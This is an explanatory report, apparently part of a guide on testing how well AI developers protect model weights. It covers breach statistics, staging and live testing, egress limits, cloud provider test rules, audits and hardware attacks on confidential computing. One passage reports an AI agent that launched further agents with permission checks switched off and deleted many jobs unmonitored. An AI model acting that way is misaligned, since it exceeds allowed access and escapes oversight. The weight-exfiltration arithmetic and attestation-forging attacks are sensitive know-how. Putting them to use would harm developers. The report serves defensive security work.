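Two large studies give figures for how attackers first got in. Verizon's covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, and defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. Mandiant's draws on more than 500,000 hours of its investigations in 2025 and counts only the cases where it could identify the attacker's first step. SecurityWeek also reported Mandiant's separate figures for break-ins to cloud services.

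| Source | Cases counted | Software flaws | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | About 20,000 breaches, leaving out accidents and misuse of legitimate access | 31% | Phishing 16%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, all cases | Investigations with a known first step | 32% | Voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6%, insiders 6% |
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant's cloud cases | Investigations of cloud break-ins | 6% | Voice phishing 23%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% |

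The last column adds up to about 22% for Verizon, 23% for Mandiant overall and 52% for Mandiant's cloud cases. The cloud figure is the most interesting for a developer that rents its computing power, as Tarnbrook does. But SecurityWeek attributes much of the voice phishing to two criminal groups, and the campaigns Mandiant describes targeted online business applications, which are very different from a training cluster.

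The totals are only roughly comparable. Verizon's leaves out misuse by insiders, such as an employee selling data. Most of Mandiant's insiders were North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, but Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their logins. Both studies count stolen passwords separately, at 13% of Verizon's cases and 9% of Mandiant's, though some of those passwords may have come from earlier phishing.

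Verizon also reports a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but this much broader measure covers any unintentional human contribution, not only cases where an attacker got in by deceiving someone.

Results differ in other samples. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) puts phishing at over a third of that quarter's cases with a known entry route. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that an IBM study of 602 breached organisations found voice and text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and other social engineering, such as impersonating the help desk, in 13%.

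None of these figures includes a share for physical entry. Mandiant does not name it as an entry route, and Verizon records physical actions as a type of attack but does not list them among the main ways attackers get in. The typical attacker in these studies has little reason to visit anyone's office, so these figures do not show that the risk is negligible.

That is the main reason not to apply the figures to model weights. Ransomware was involved in 48% of Verizon's breaches, and Verizon says it now collects data in bulk from large extortion campaigns. A gang that wants money from any company can use one software flaw to attack hundreds of victims remotely. A thief who wants one developer's weights has to get into that developer, and will choose the weakest route. If the internet-facing systems are well secured, that route could well be deceiving the help desk or entering the office.

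The figures also cover only successful attacks that someone later investigated. They don't measure how often each method fails, and they probably under-represent thefts that are hard to detect. The finding that only 6% of intrusions began with an insider therefore doesn't justify leaving insiders out of a test of weight protection.

### Cases at AI developers

Little is publicly known about how intruders have broken into AI developers, partly because companies rarely explain it. The clearest cases are at large technology companies that also build AI models. RAND attributes Operation Aurora, an attack that exposed trade secrets at Google and other American companies, to a targeted phishing campaign. It also describes how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, obtained sensitive information from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The group's methods included targeted phishing and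 SIM swapping, in which an attacker gets a victim's phone number moved to the attacker's phone to receive the victim's login codes.

None of these is a known theft of model weights, and a company's general systems may be easier to enter than the ones that hold its weights. But they do suggest that competent companies can fall for such tricks too. The case of the worker at an Anthropic contractor who reportedly gained access to Mythos is different, because he already had a position of trust and reached a restricted model but not, as far as anyone has reported, its weights.

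Anthropic treats social engineering and physical entry as threats to its model weights. In its 2025 description, it lists phishing, device theft, office break-ins, surveillance implants and the coercion of employees. It also cites penetration tests and red-team exercises as checks on its defences, but does not say whether the testers could phone staff or enter an office, so readers can't tell which of these threats the tests covered.

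### What can stand in for the missing attacks

A developer that won't allow a full attack on its people and buildings has four main substitutes.

| Substitute | What it restores | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up from a compromised laptop | The later steps: searching the network, gaining permissions, reaching and copying the weights | How hard it is to take over the laptop, and any alarm the attempt would raise |
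| Consented phishing and help-desk trial | Mail filters, login keys, reset checks, staff reports | Staff who had no warning, slow and patient approaches, bribes and threats |
| Separate physical test | Doors, guards, visitor checks, sweeps for devices | Homes, travel, use of force, and data centres the developer does not own |
| Walk-through on paper | A reasoned view of bribery, coercion and other acts that nobody can stage | Whether people and systems behave as described |

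A leg-up is access that the developer gives testers so that they can continue past a step they were not allowed to attempt. It is usually the best value of the four, since it costs little more than a laptop and an account and opens up everything from step 4 onwards. The scope should specify whether the laptop simulates one that was stolen or one that an attacker controls remotely while its owner works. A stolen laptop is locked and encrypted, and its owner will probably report it missing, while a remotely controlled one is unlocked and logged in, perhaps with the security key plugged in.

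It should also specify whose laptop the test starts from. Starting from a recruiter's account mostly tests whether the company keeps its office network apart from its research systems, while starting from the account of someone who can request access to the weights tests the last few defences. The second choice can be fair even to a developer whose promise excludes insiders with that kind of access. Anthropic's promise in 2025 excluded them but covered criminal groups, and a criminal who takes over such an insider's laptop has the same permissions as the insider.

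How the developer sets up the leg-up can remove further defences from the test. Anthropic's laptops, for example, are meant to run only approved programs. If a developer adds the testers' remote-control tool to its approved list, the test won't cover that safeguard, so someone should separately try to run an unapproved program. The usual monitoring should stay on, and the security team should not know which laptop the testers are using.

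If testers are given a well-placed laptop as a leg-up and still can't reach the weights, that is better evidence about the inner defences than six weeks of failing to get in. If they do reach the weights, the developer may reply that no real attacker would have got the laptop. That may be true, but the developer has no evidence for it unless it has also tested that step.

A consented trial can supply some of this evidence. The developer tells staff that trials will happen over the next few months, agrees on the cover stories with their representatives, and promises that nobody will be disciplined for being fooled. The testers report totals to the developer, without names. General notice spoils the surprise much less than a date would, though staff will probably still be warier than usual.

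The trial should cover phone calls and text messages as well as email. In the simulated attacks that Verizon examined, the median success rate through voice and text messages was 40% higher than through email, although only 35 of the campaigns used a channel other than email. For a help-desk trial, a few researchers can agree to let testers impersonate them. The testers then call the help desk and ask for a reset, and a supervisor who knows about the trial cancels any reset that is granted.

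It is easy to read too much into a small trial. If the help desk refuses all ten test callers, the true chance of fooling it could still be as high as 26% per call, because a help desk with that weakness would refuse ten independent callers in a row about 5% of the time. Ten refusals are encouraging, but an attacker can improve the odds by calling more than once.

A separate physical test avoids some of the danger of a surprise break-in. Testers can try to enter the office during working hours, with the landlord's written permission and the guards' supervisor aware of the plan. A useful goal is to plug a harmless, labelled device into the network and see how long it stays there. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes routine sweeps for unauthorised devices where the weights are kept. A developer that also sweeps its offices can use the device to test those sweeps, which are not working if it is still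 there after a month.

Running the physical test separately can leave an attack path untested. One team may show that it can get a device onto the office network, and another that it can't break in from the internet, but nobody tries to reach the weights from the device. The developer can close this gap by giving the network team a connection through the socket the device used, which turns the result of the physical test into another leg-up.

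A walk-through on paper is the weakest of the four because nobody attacks anything. The testers ask the people who run each defence what would happen at every step of a chosen attack. A walk-through is still the only reasonable way to examine some threats, since no tester should bribe or blackmail an employee. It works best when the testers ask for records as well as descriptions. If the head of support says that staff always call a manager before a reset, the testers can check the notes from the last 50 resets. Good notes would show that staff follow the rule with honest callers, though a practised liar might still get round it.

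Tarnbrook could combine these without spending much more. It could give two of its testers a researcher's laptop on the first day, while the other two keep looking for a way in from the internet. Ten help-desk calls and a daytime test of the office would cover much of what remains. Bribery is harder to cover, because giving testers the laptop shows what a corrupt researcher could take but not how likely any of Tarnbrook's researchers is to accept an offer.

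## Leaving out live training and serving clusters

Tarnbrook's third exclusion bars testers from the live training and serving clusters, which hold two of its three real copies of the weights. The testers get a staging environment instead. The test is less informative the more staging differs from production, and staging environments tend to be tidier in the places where someone trying to steal the weights would look.

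### Why developers keep testers out

A large training run spreads one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one crashed machine can stall all the others. Developers limit the damage by saving complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and restarting from the latest one. Suppose Tarnbrook rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, saves a checkpoint every hour and needs two hours to restart. A tester who crashes the run wastes at most three hours of chip time, or $60,000. That is small compared with the cost of a large run, but silent damage would be worse. If a tester's tool alters a file that the run depends on, training may continue for weeks before anyone notices, and restarting won't help if the checkpoints contain the same fault.

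A serving cluster holds customers' requests and the model's answers while it processes them. A tester who takes over one of its servers could read both, even though the developer may have promised customers that no outsider would. A tester who crashes enough servers causes an outage.

The test can also expose the weights. Testers may need an account, an opening in the firewall or a remote-control tool inside the cluster. Someone else could use any of these until the developer removes it. A thief who has already broken into the testing firm would gain whatever access its staff hold.

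These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't justify Tarnbrook's ban on all contact, since checking which employees can read a folder doesn't crash anything.

### What a staging environment leaves out

A test of a staging environment can miss excess access that has built up in production over years. Staging accounts often date from the day someone built the environment. In production, an engineer may have changed teams and kept her old access, or an automated job may have broad permissions because nobody worked out which ones it needed. Staging can also look worse than production. Staff may share passwords in staging because it contains nothing valuable, and testers may then break in through a weakness that production doesn't have, so someone has to check each finding against the live system.

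Staff also make exceptions to the rules when a deadline is close, and then forget to remove them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' account of a report by Anthropic, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. A newly built staging cluster would probably not have had the old instructions. The case also supports the developers' caution, since Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs.

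An exception can also turn off the logging that would reveal its effects. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block biological weapons content. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A similar setting on a weights server could leave the security team equally unaware of what its controls would have caught, though this case did not involve protecting weights.

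Forgotten copies of the weights are an even simpler problem. A researcher may have copied a checkpoint to another disk to investigate a fault and left it there. Staging can't contain that copy, so even a skilled tester won't find it there.

Monitoring is also hard to reproduce because developers tune their alarms to their normal traffic. Some faults are so rare that only production has enough traffic to reveal them. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it began adding digital signatures to all its internal model traffic while building a system to check that outputs come from the right weights. The signatures revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Outsiders can also test live monitoring. In early 2026, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses,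 according to ai.rud.is.

### Limits on outgoing data

The last big difference is the number of routes by which data can leave. It matters most for egress limits, which cap how fast data can flow out of the machines that hold the weights. Several developers and researchers have taken up this defence.

Egress limits work because a model is much larger than its answers. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, while the weights take up terabytes. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

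In May 2025 Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and experimental. To build them, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had significantly compromised its other defences. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic no longer calls the limits preliminary, but it claims only that they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The limits are still among the ten controls in the August report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six. The May 2025 and February 2026 descriptions don't include the cap or the number of exits, so outsiders can't calculate from them how long a theft would take.

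Invented figures for Tarnbrook show why both numbers matter. Suppose each exit can carry 1 megabyte per second. The weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, so sending them through one exit takes 2 million seconds, about 23 days. Sending them through 40 exits at once takes 50,000 seconds, about 14 hours.

Suppose that staging has one exit and that the security team needs two days to notice and stop a suspicious transfer. The testers get about 170 gigabytes of the dummy file out before the team cuts them off. That is less than 9% of the file, so Tarnbrook passes. A thief using all 40 exits in production would have finished 34 hours before the two days were up.

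Forty exits is a plausible number. A cluster may have separate routes for customers' answers, software updates, logs, backups and remote administration, and a developer may have clusters in several places. Anthropic, for example, serves its main models directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some exits may also be unplanned, like the internet connection that Irregular mistakenly left open in its model evaluations.

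A thief can also shrink the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that a thief could probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter (a learned number) if he retrained the model afterwards. If Tarnbrook stores each parameter in 16 bits, its 2-terabyte file would shrink to about 125 gigabytes.

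| File the thief sends | Through one exit | Through 40 exits |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 TB | 23 days | 14 hours |
| Compressed weights, 125 GB | 35 hours | 52 minutes |

With compression, even the staging result looks bad, because 35 hours is less than the two days the security team needs. The thief does have to run the compression inside Tarnbrook's network, which gives the team another chance to catch him, and he has to pay for the retraining. A dummy file of random numbers doesn't compress, so a good test uses a 125-gigabyte dummy as well as the full-sized one.

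Tarnbrook could lower the cap, but it would have to limit the 40 exits to a combined 1 megabyte per second for a theft of the full weights to take 23 days. If its customers normally receive a total of 20 megabytes of text per second, that limit would block 95% of the traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests easing this conflict by compressing the answers, which would let a developer set a stricter limit because text compresses much better than weights. The most capable model could also send very short answers to a weaker one, which would write out the full text.

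Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft standard for SL5. They would cut the whole network off from the outside world and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit would be low enough to make stealing the weights impractically slow, even if nobody noticed the theft. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave those machines.

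A company that sells access to its models over the internet can't isolate itself that completely. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes, mostly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and planned to move some serving systems into isolated environments soon.

Customer traffic can also hide a slow theft. A thief who sends out 1 megabyte per second, spread across the 40 exits, adds only 5% to Tarnbrook's normal 20 megabytes per second. Stealing the full weights at that rate takes 23 days, but the security team may not notice the increase. In a staging environment without customers, the same transfer would be almost the only traffic.

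The federal security control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt requires organisations to test whether data can get out, but lets each organisation choose how often. A developer should also specify where to run the test, because a test in staging shows whether the limiting software works, while a test in production shows whether the developer put it on every exit.

### How banks test live systems

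European regulators have banks test live systems, even though banks also worry about outages and customer data. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out one method. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to undergo similar tests, called threat-led penetration tests. DORA defines these as tests of the firm's "critical live production systems", according to Springlex (2025), which hosts an unofficial copy of the detailed rules. Those rules follow TIBER-EU's method, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025) reports that the euro area's central banks updated TIBER-EU in February 2025 to match them. The Bank of England has run a comparable scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

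A TIBER-EU test goes roughly as follows.

1. The bank appoints a small control team, which plans the test, manages its risks and keeps it secret. ECB guidance says the bank's defenders have no foreknowledge of the test.
2. Before any attack, the control team assesses what could go wrong, such as a crash or the loss of sensitive data, and decides how to limit the harm.
3. A threat intelligence firm investigates who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The testers build their attacks on this research. The control team sets "flags", which are targets that the testers try to reach.
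4. The testers attack the live systems. The control team follows their progress and can halt the test if it becomes dangerous.
5. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, as The Art of Service's *ECB TIBER-EU Framework* describes.
6. If the test would otherwise end early, the control team can propose that testers and defenders work together on a specific part of the attack. The ECB (2025) allows this only as a last resort and with the agreement of the test manager, who oversees the test for the authorities.

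The Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of CBEST test findings. Recurring problems include weak passwords, excessive permissions and monitoring that misses intruders. A new staging environment probably wouldn't reproduce many of these. The schemes also suggest that regulators consider the risks of live testing manageable, but don't show how often a test has caused an outage.

Most of the safeguards would work for an AI developer. Tarnbrook already limits knowledge of the test to three people and has conditions for stopping it. Those three could become a control team that assesses each technique separately, instead of banning every technique on the live clusters. Tarnbrook could also use leg-ups there. For example, if testers can't break into the serving cluster within a week, the control team could give them an ordinary engineer's login.

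The method suits serving clusters better than training clusters. Banks usually have spare systems that take over when one fails. A serving cluster can be similar, with many machines running the same model, so if a tester crashes one, the others can handle its customers. A training run is much more fragile because its machines depend on one another. But training pauses between runs and during planned maintenance, when testers can do less harm.

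TIBER-EU's oversight is harder for AI developers to copy. Under TIBER-EU, an official can object if a bank wants to avoid a difficult part of the test. A developer that commissions its own test has nobody in that role unless it appoints someone. A developer also has more reason than a bank to worry about access it opens for the testers and forgets to close, because it can't recall stolen weights, while a bank can often correct a false payment.

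### Between staging and a full live test

A developer that isn't ready for a full attack on production has several cheaper options.

| Approach | What the testers do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only testing | Inspect live permissions, settings, file lists and traffic records | Whether defenders notice an attack and whether controls stop it |
| Agreed window | Attack the real cluster when an outage would do least harm | Faults that appear only under normal load or that staff fix beforehand |
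| Isolated slice | Attack a few production machines that the developer has taken out of service | The real exits, which the isolation closes |
| Dummy weight file in the real store | Try to reach the dummy and send it out among real traffic | Forgotten copies of the weights elsewhere |

Read-only testing is usually the best place to start, because it covers permissions, exceptions, forgotten copies and exits at little risk. To find forgotten copies, testers can list every large file and compare the list with the developer's register of weights. They should also add up the sizes of folders, since developers often split weights into many smaller files. The testers' account should not be able to open the weights themselves. A thief could still use the account to see where everything is, so the developer should delete it as soon as the work ends.

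An agreed window lets testers use a much wider range of attacks, but staff who know the date may fix weaknesses first. The developer can reduce this problem by agreeing on a month and telling only the control team the exact days. It can also record the cluster's settings beforehand, to detect changes such as an exception removed the day before the attack.

To create an isolated slice, the developer should take machines directly from production and remove the customer data and real weights, but leave the software, accounts and monitoring unchanged. If it reinstalls everything, it has built another staging environment. If testers find a password on the slice that might also work on the rest of production, they should report it without trying it there, and the control team can check whether it works.

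Putting a dummy in the real store tests the most at once, because the testers have to get past the real permissions, alarms and exits. But transferring the dummy out may take capacity from customers, so the control team should be able to slow the transfer.

Tarnbrook could spend the first week on read-only testing and use the results to list its exits. Then the testers could send a 1-gigabyte file through each one. At 1 megabyte per second, this takes about 17 minutes per exit, or 11 hours for all 40 in turn. If a transfer finishes much faster, that exit doesn't have a working cap. Sending data through all 40 at once for about a minute, at a quiet hour, would show whether anything limits the total rate. After that, the testers could go after a dummy in the serving cluster. The training cluster can wait for the next gap between runs, as long as the contract sets a deadline. Without one, a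 developer racing to finish its next model may never find a convenient time.

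## Leaving out the cloud provider's infrastructure

Tarnbrook's fourth exclusion bars attacks on its cloud provider's infrastructure. The live clusters run on the provider's chips, in its buildings and under its management software, so anyone who controls them may be able to copy the weights without attacking Tarnbrook. Tarnbrook can't lift this exclusion by itself, so it needs other evidence about the security of the infrastructure its testers can't attack.

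### Why a customer can't authorise the attack

Cloud providers often split one physical machine into several virtual machines and rent them to different customers, or tenants. Software called the hypervisor keeps the tenants apart. A separate management system, the control plane, creates, moves and shuts down the virtual machines. A large AI developer may rent whole machines so that no other tenant shares its chips, but the provider still runs the control plane, the network and the building.

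If Tarnbrook's testers broke through a hypervisor, they could reach another company's payroll records. That company never agreed to a test, and Tarnbrook can't agree on its behalf. An attack on the control plane could affect even more customers. The test would look like a real intrusion to the provider's security staff, who might call the police.

### What the providers allow

The main providers publish rules for customers who want to run security tests. The table compares the rules of the three largest, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft and Google, with those of Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips.

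| Provider | What customers may test without asking | What needs notice or consent | What stays off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Their own accounts | Red-team exercises, simulated phishing, malware tests | AWS's services and any infrastructure outside the account |
| Microsoft | Their own resources | Other customers' systems, with the owner's permission | Microsoft's staff; any use of a flaw beyond proving that it exists |
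| Google | Their own projects | Tests of Google's services, if the contract expressly permits them | Other customers' applications |
| CoreWeave | Their own environment, if the test doesn't affect CoreWeave | Disruptive tests, with 14 days' notice | CoreWeave's systems, without written consent |
| Oracle | Nothing | Their own resources (notice); services such as computing and storage (approval) | The control plane, container layers, other tenants, Oracle's staff |

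A test of weight protection can need more permission than the second column suggests. AWS asks for a request form at least 14 business days before a red-team exercise, with a full description of the plan and its risks. Tarnbrook's test has a goal and checks whether the defenders notice, so it probably needs the form. Even for ordinary penetration tests, AWS waives approval only for certain services, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*. A 2024 copy of a help-forum answer, *Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions*, lists Amazon's virtual machines among those services but not its main storage service. Anyone planning to attack the weights' storage should check the current list.

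Microsoft stopped requiring approval for security tests on Azure, its cloud service, in June 2017. Outside testers still need written authorisation from the customer, which Microsoft won't grant on the customer's behalf. Microsoft is unusually open to tests of the separation between customers, and encourages them to set up trial accounts and test whether one can reach another. Customers may also try to break out of certain shared containers, which keep different customers' programs apart on the same machine, provided they stop as soon as they succeed and report the flaw.

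Testers who find a flaw in Azure's defenses may not go on to explore Microsoft's internal network, collect passwords or move to another machine. They also may not use other people's passwords, even ones that have leaked publicly. A thief would do all of this, so a test on Azure can show that a flaw exists but not whether it leads to anyone's model weights. Microsoft's rules specifically list model weights among the data that testers may not extract without permission.

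Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* says customers don't need to notify Google before testing, but their tests must affect only their own projects. Google's acceptable use policy bans searching its services for vulnerabilities unless the customer's contract allows it. A developer that spends heavily with one provider may be able to negotiate such a clause. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans customers from probing its systems, even passively, without prior written consent.

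Oracle's rules are the strictest of the five. A customer must give five business days' notice before testing its own resources. Without written approval or another contractual right, a test can last at most ten consecutive days, and the customer can run only one a year for each service. Outside testers normally have to come from Oracle's list. Tarnbrook's six-week test would exceed the ten-day limit, so a developer on Oracle's cloud would have to negotiate for more time or accept a much shorter test. A 2024 copy of Oracle's policy also bans physical tests of its facilities.

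Oracle treats the findings as confidential and bars customers from sharing them with third parties other than the testers. CoreWeave asks customers to keep any vulnerability reports private unless both sides agree to publish. So if a developer's test summary doesn't mention the provider, outsiders can't assume that the testers found nothing in the provider's infrastructure.

### Where responsibility changes hands

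Providers call the division of work between themselves and their customers "shared responsibility". CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns the data centres, power, computing, storage and network to CoreWeave, and the application, access and data layers to the customer. Google tells customers that they must secure the software they install because Google can't see what it is.

For Tarnbrook's serving cluster, the division looks roughly like this.

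| Layer | Who controls it | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file, permissions, encryption keys | Tarnbrook | Tarnbrook's testers |
| Serving software and operating system | Tarnbrook | Tarnbrook's testers |
| Account settings and firewall rules | Tarnbrook, using the provider's tools | Tarnbrook's testers |
| Hypervisor and control plane | Provider | Audits, or a test that the provider agrees to |
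| Chips, memory and their built-in software | Provider and chip maker | Audits, and signed statements from the chips |
| Building, guards and technicians | Provider, perhaps also a landlord | Audits and site visits |

The third row is the easiest to exclude by accident. If a contract puts "the cloud" out of scope without defining it, testers may also skip the developer's own settings. Mistakes in those settings can let every employee read a storage folder, or let a build system create machines inside the weights cluster. All five providers let customers test for such mistakes, although Oracle asks for notice and AWS may ask for a form.

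Encryption can involve both the developer and the provider. Google, for example, encrypts stored data and data travelling between its data centres. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but gives less protection against someone who can request the key from the key service. Tarnbrook could keep the key on its own servers, but the chips would still have to work with decrypted weights. A readable copy therefore sits in memory whenever the model is running, and someone who can read that memory can get the weights without the encrypted file or the key.

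### What an audit report covers

Developers commonly fill the gap with audit reports. Anthropic held four security certifications or attestations in May 2025, including SOC 2 Type 2. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

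The auditor can treat a supplier such as a cloud provider in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's relevant controls as well as the developer's. This requires the supplier's cooperation, which a large cloud company has little reason to give each customer. Under the carve-out method, the usual choice for big providers, the developer lists the controls it assumes the supplier has. The auditor examines how the developer monitors the supplier but doesn't test the supplier's controls.

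Suppose Tarnbrook's report carves out the provider and assumes that the provider cancels the door badge of any technician who leaves. To check this, a reader needs the provider's own SOC 2 report, and should look for that control, any failures the auditor found, and the regions and services covered. That report may in turn carve out another company, such as the landlord that employs the guards.

The provider's report also lists what customers must do themselves. If Tarnbrook assumes that the provider reviews access to a support account and the provider assumes that Tarnbrook does, both companies can get clean reports while nobody reviews it. The reports' dates can also leave a gap. If Tarnbrook's report runs to December and the provider's stops in September, no audit covers the provider for the last three months. Providers often cover such gaps with a letter from their own management, which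 is weaker evidence than an audit.

Auditors usually check a sample of records. If the provider failed to cancel 5% of leavers' badges, an auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would find no failures about 28% of the time (0.95^25). Auditors also don't normally try to get into a data hall with an old badge. A SOC 2 report is decent evidence that a company follows its routines, which matters because many break-ins exploit neglected ones. It is much weaker evidence that those routines would stop a skilled attacker who is looking for a way around them.

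Providers also commission their own penetration tests. Oracle gives customers summaries of the tests for some of its services under a non-disclosure agreement. Tarnbrook should read such a summary as sceptically as an outsider would read Tarnbrook's. It should check whether the testers started as an ordinary tenant and tried to reach another tenant, and whether anyone tried to enter a building. A test of a database service in one region provides little evidence about the security of AI chips in another.

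Anthropic also sets conditions for partners that host its models. Its 2025 list includes protection against insiders, approval for access, separation between systems, activity logs and penetration testing. The list is sensible, but it doesn't specify who tests the partner or what the testers may attack.

### Confidential computing and attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing addresses the readable copy in memory. It is meant to let a customer run software on a machine without trusting the provider's hypervisor or administrators.

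1. The processor runs the serving software in a protected area and encrypts whatever that area writes to main memory. The key stays inside the processor, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
2. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed statement is an attestation.
3. A key server under Tarnbrook's control checks the signature and the fingerprint.
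4. If both are right, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Recent Nvidia AI chips extend the protection by encrypting data sent between the main processor and the AI chip. Tarnbrook's testers can attack much of this protection without touching the provider's layers. For example, they can alter the serving software and check whether the key server still releases the key.

In 2025, two teams of researchers showed that someone with access to the hardware could defeat the protection. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

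The first attack, Battering RAM, came from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium. It used a board that cost about $50 and worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts up, so it passes the start-up checks. Once the attacker switches it on, it redirects memory addresses so that protected data appears where the attacker can access it. The attack broke protections on both Intel and AMD processors.

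The second, TEE.fail, came from a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000, including a board that only reads memory traffic and does not alter it. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, and the team used the repetitions to recover secret signing keys. They could then forge attestations, including ones that made unprotected work on an Nvidia AI chip look protected. Step 3 depends on those signatures, so a key server that accepted a forged attestation would send the weights key to the attacker's machine.

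An attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its system software. A remote hacker is unlikely to get both, but a technician working with one of the provider's administrators might. Neither team took model weights from a commercial cloud.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia answered that physical attacks lie outside the threat model for these products, meaning the attacks they are designed to stop. Confidential computing still makes it harder for the provider's administrators to abuse their access through software, which is how most of them work. But a developer that buys it for protection against the data center's owner, who can physically reach the hardware, is relying on a promise the chip makers haven't made.

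### Is the provider's technician an insider?

These questions came up in a public argument about Anthropic in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started it with *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protection its models needed. Version 2.2 promised that certain models would be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal their weights, including corporate espionage teams.

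Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. Anthropic's model Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions and had just been added to Microsoft's cloud, so Habryka thought its weights were probably in many ordinary data centres. On this argument, a senior executive at one of those companies could order staff to copy the weights. The staff could doctor an access log or quietly send a new copy of the model to a machine they controlled. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could then read the weights out of memory. Habryka added that most data centres hadn't adopted the measures in Anthropic's own paper on making this harder, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

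He objected that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised, but he didn't think it was being especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's weaker data centres had exposed the weights to many more attackers, but said he was "really not confident".

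Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic had relaxed its rules for the cloud, but leaves open whether those rules would stop a provider's executive. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that a policy change on 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern.

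Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point in public. The May change had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise, and he thought this exclusion covered the scenario. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability.

Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". A footnote to the policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky thought that people at a partner company could qualify, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought "insider" meant someone who worked for Anthropic. Under the broad reading, he said, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking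 its policy. He estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would expect 50 to 100.

Karnofsky's broad sense of the word is common in security work, and he had good reason to use it, because people with permission to use a system are hard to defend against, whoever pays them. But the policy's text supports Habryka's reading. In the version Anthropic reprinted, the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate requirement covers models in a partner's environment.

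Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the footnote referred to systems instead. That narrowed the disagreement a good deal, since Anthropic's promise would then include protection against a technician who can open the server but has no permission to read the weights. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka thought that level of protection unlikely.

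By this stage they were disagreeing about a fact. Another participant defended the providers by citing AWS's Nitro System, hardware that AWS says gives its staff no way to access customers' data. NCC Group, an outside security firm, had reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The reply was that attackers with enough time and free access to the hardware have a long record of breaking in. Battering RAM and TEE.fail support that reply in general, but neither tested Nitro or the machines that run Claude. An attack on one of those machines, with the provider's consent, would be much better evidence than anything either side had.

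Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers, using a different word for the excluded group, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the policy. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so anyone relying on a newer version should check whether it names compute providers and whether it distinguishes people who are allowed to read the weights from people who only have access to the machine.

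### Other suppliers

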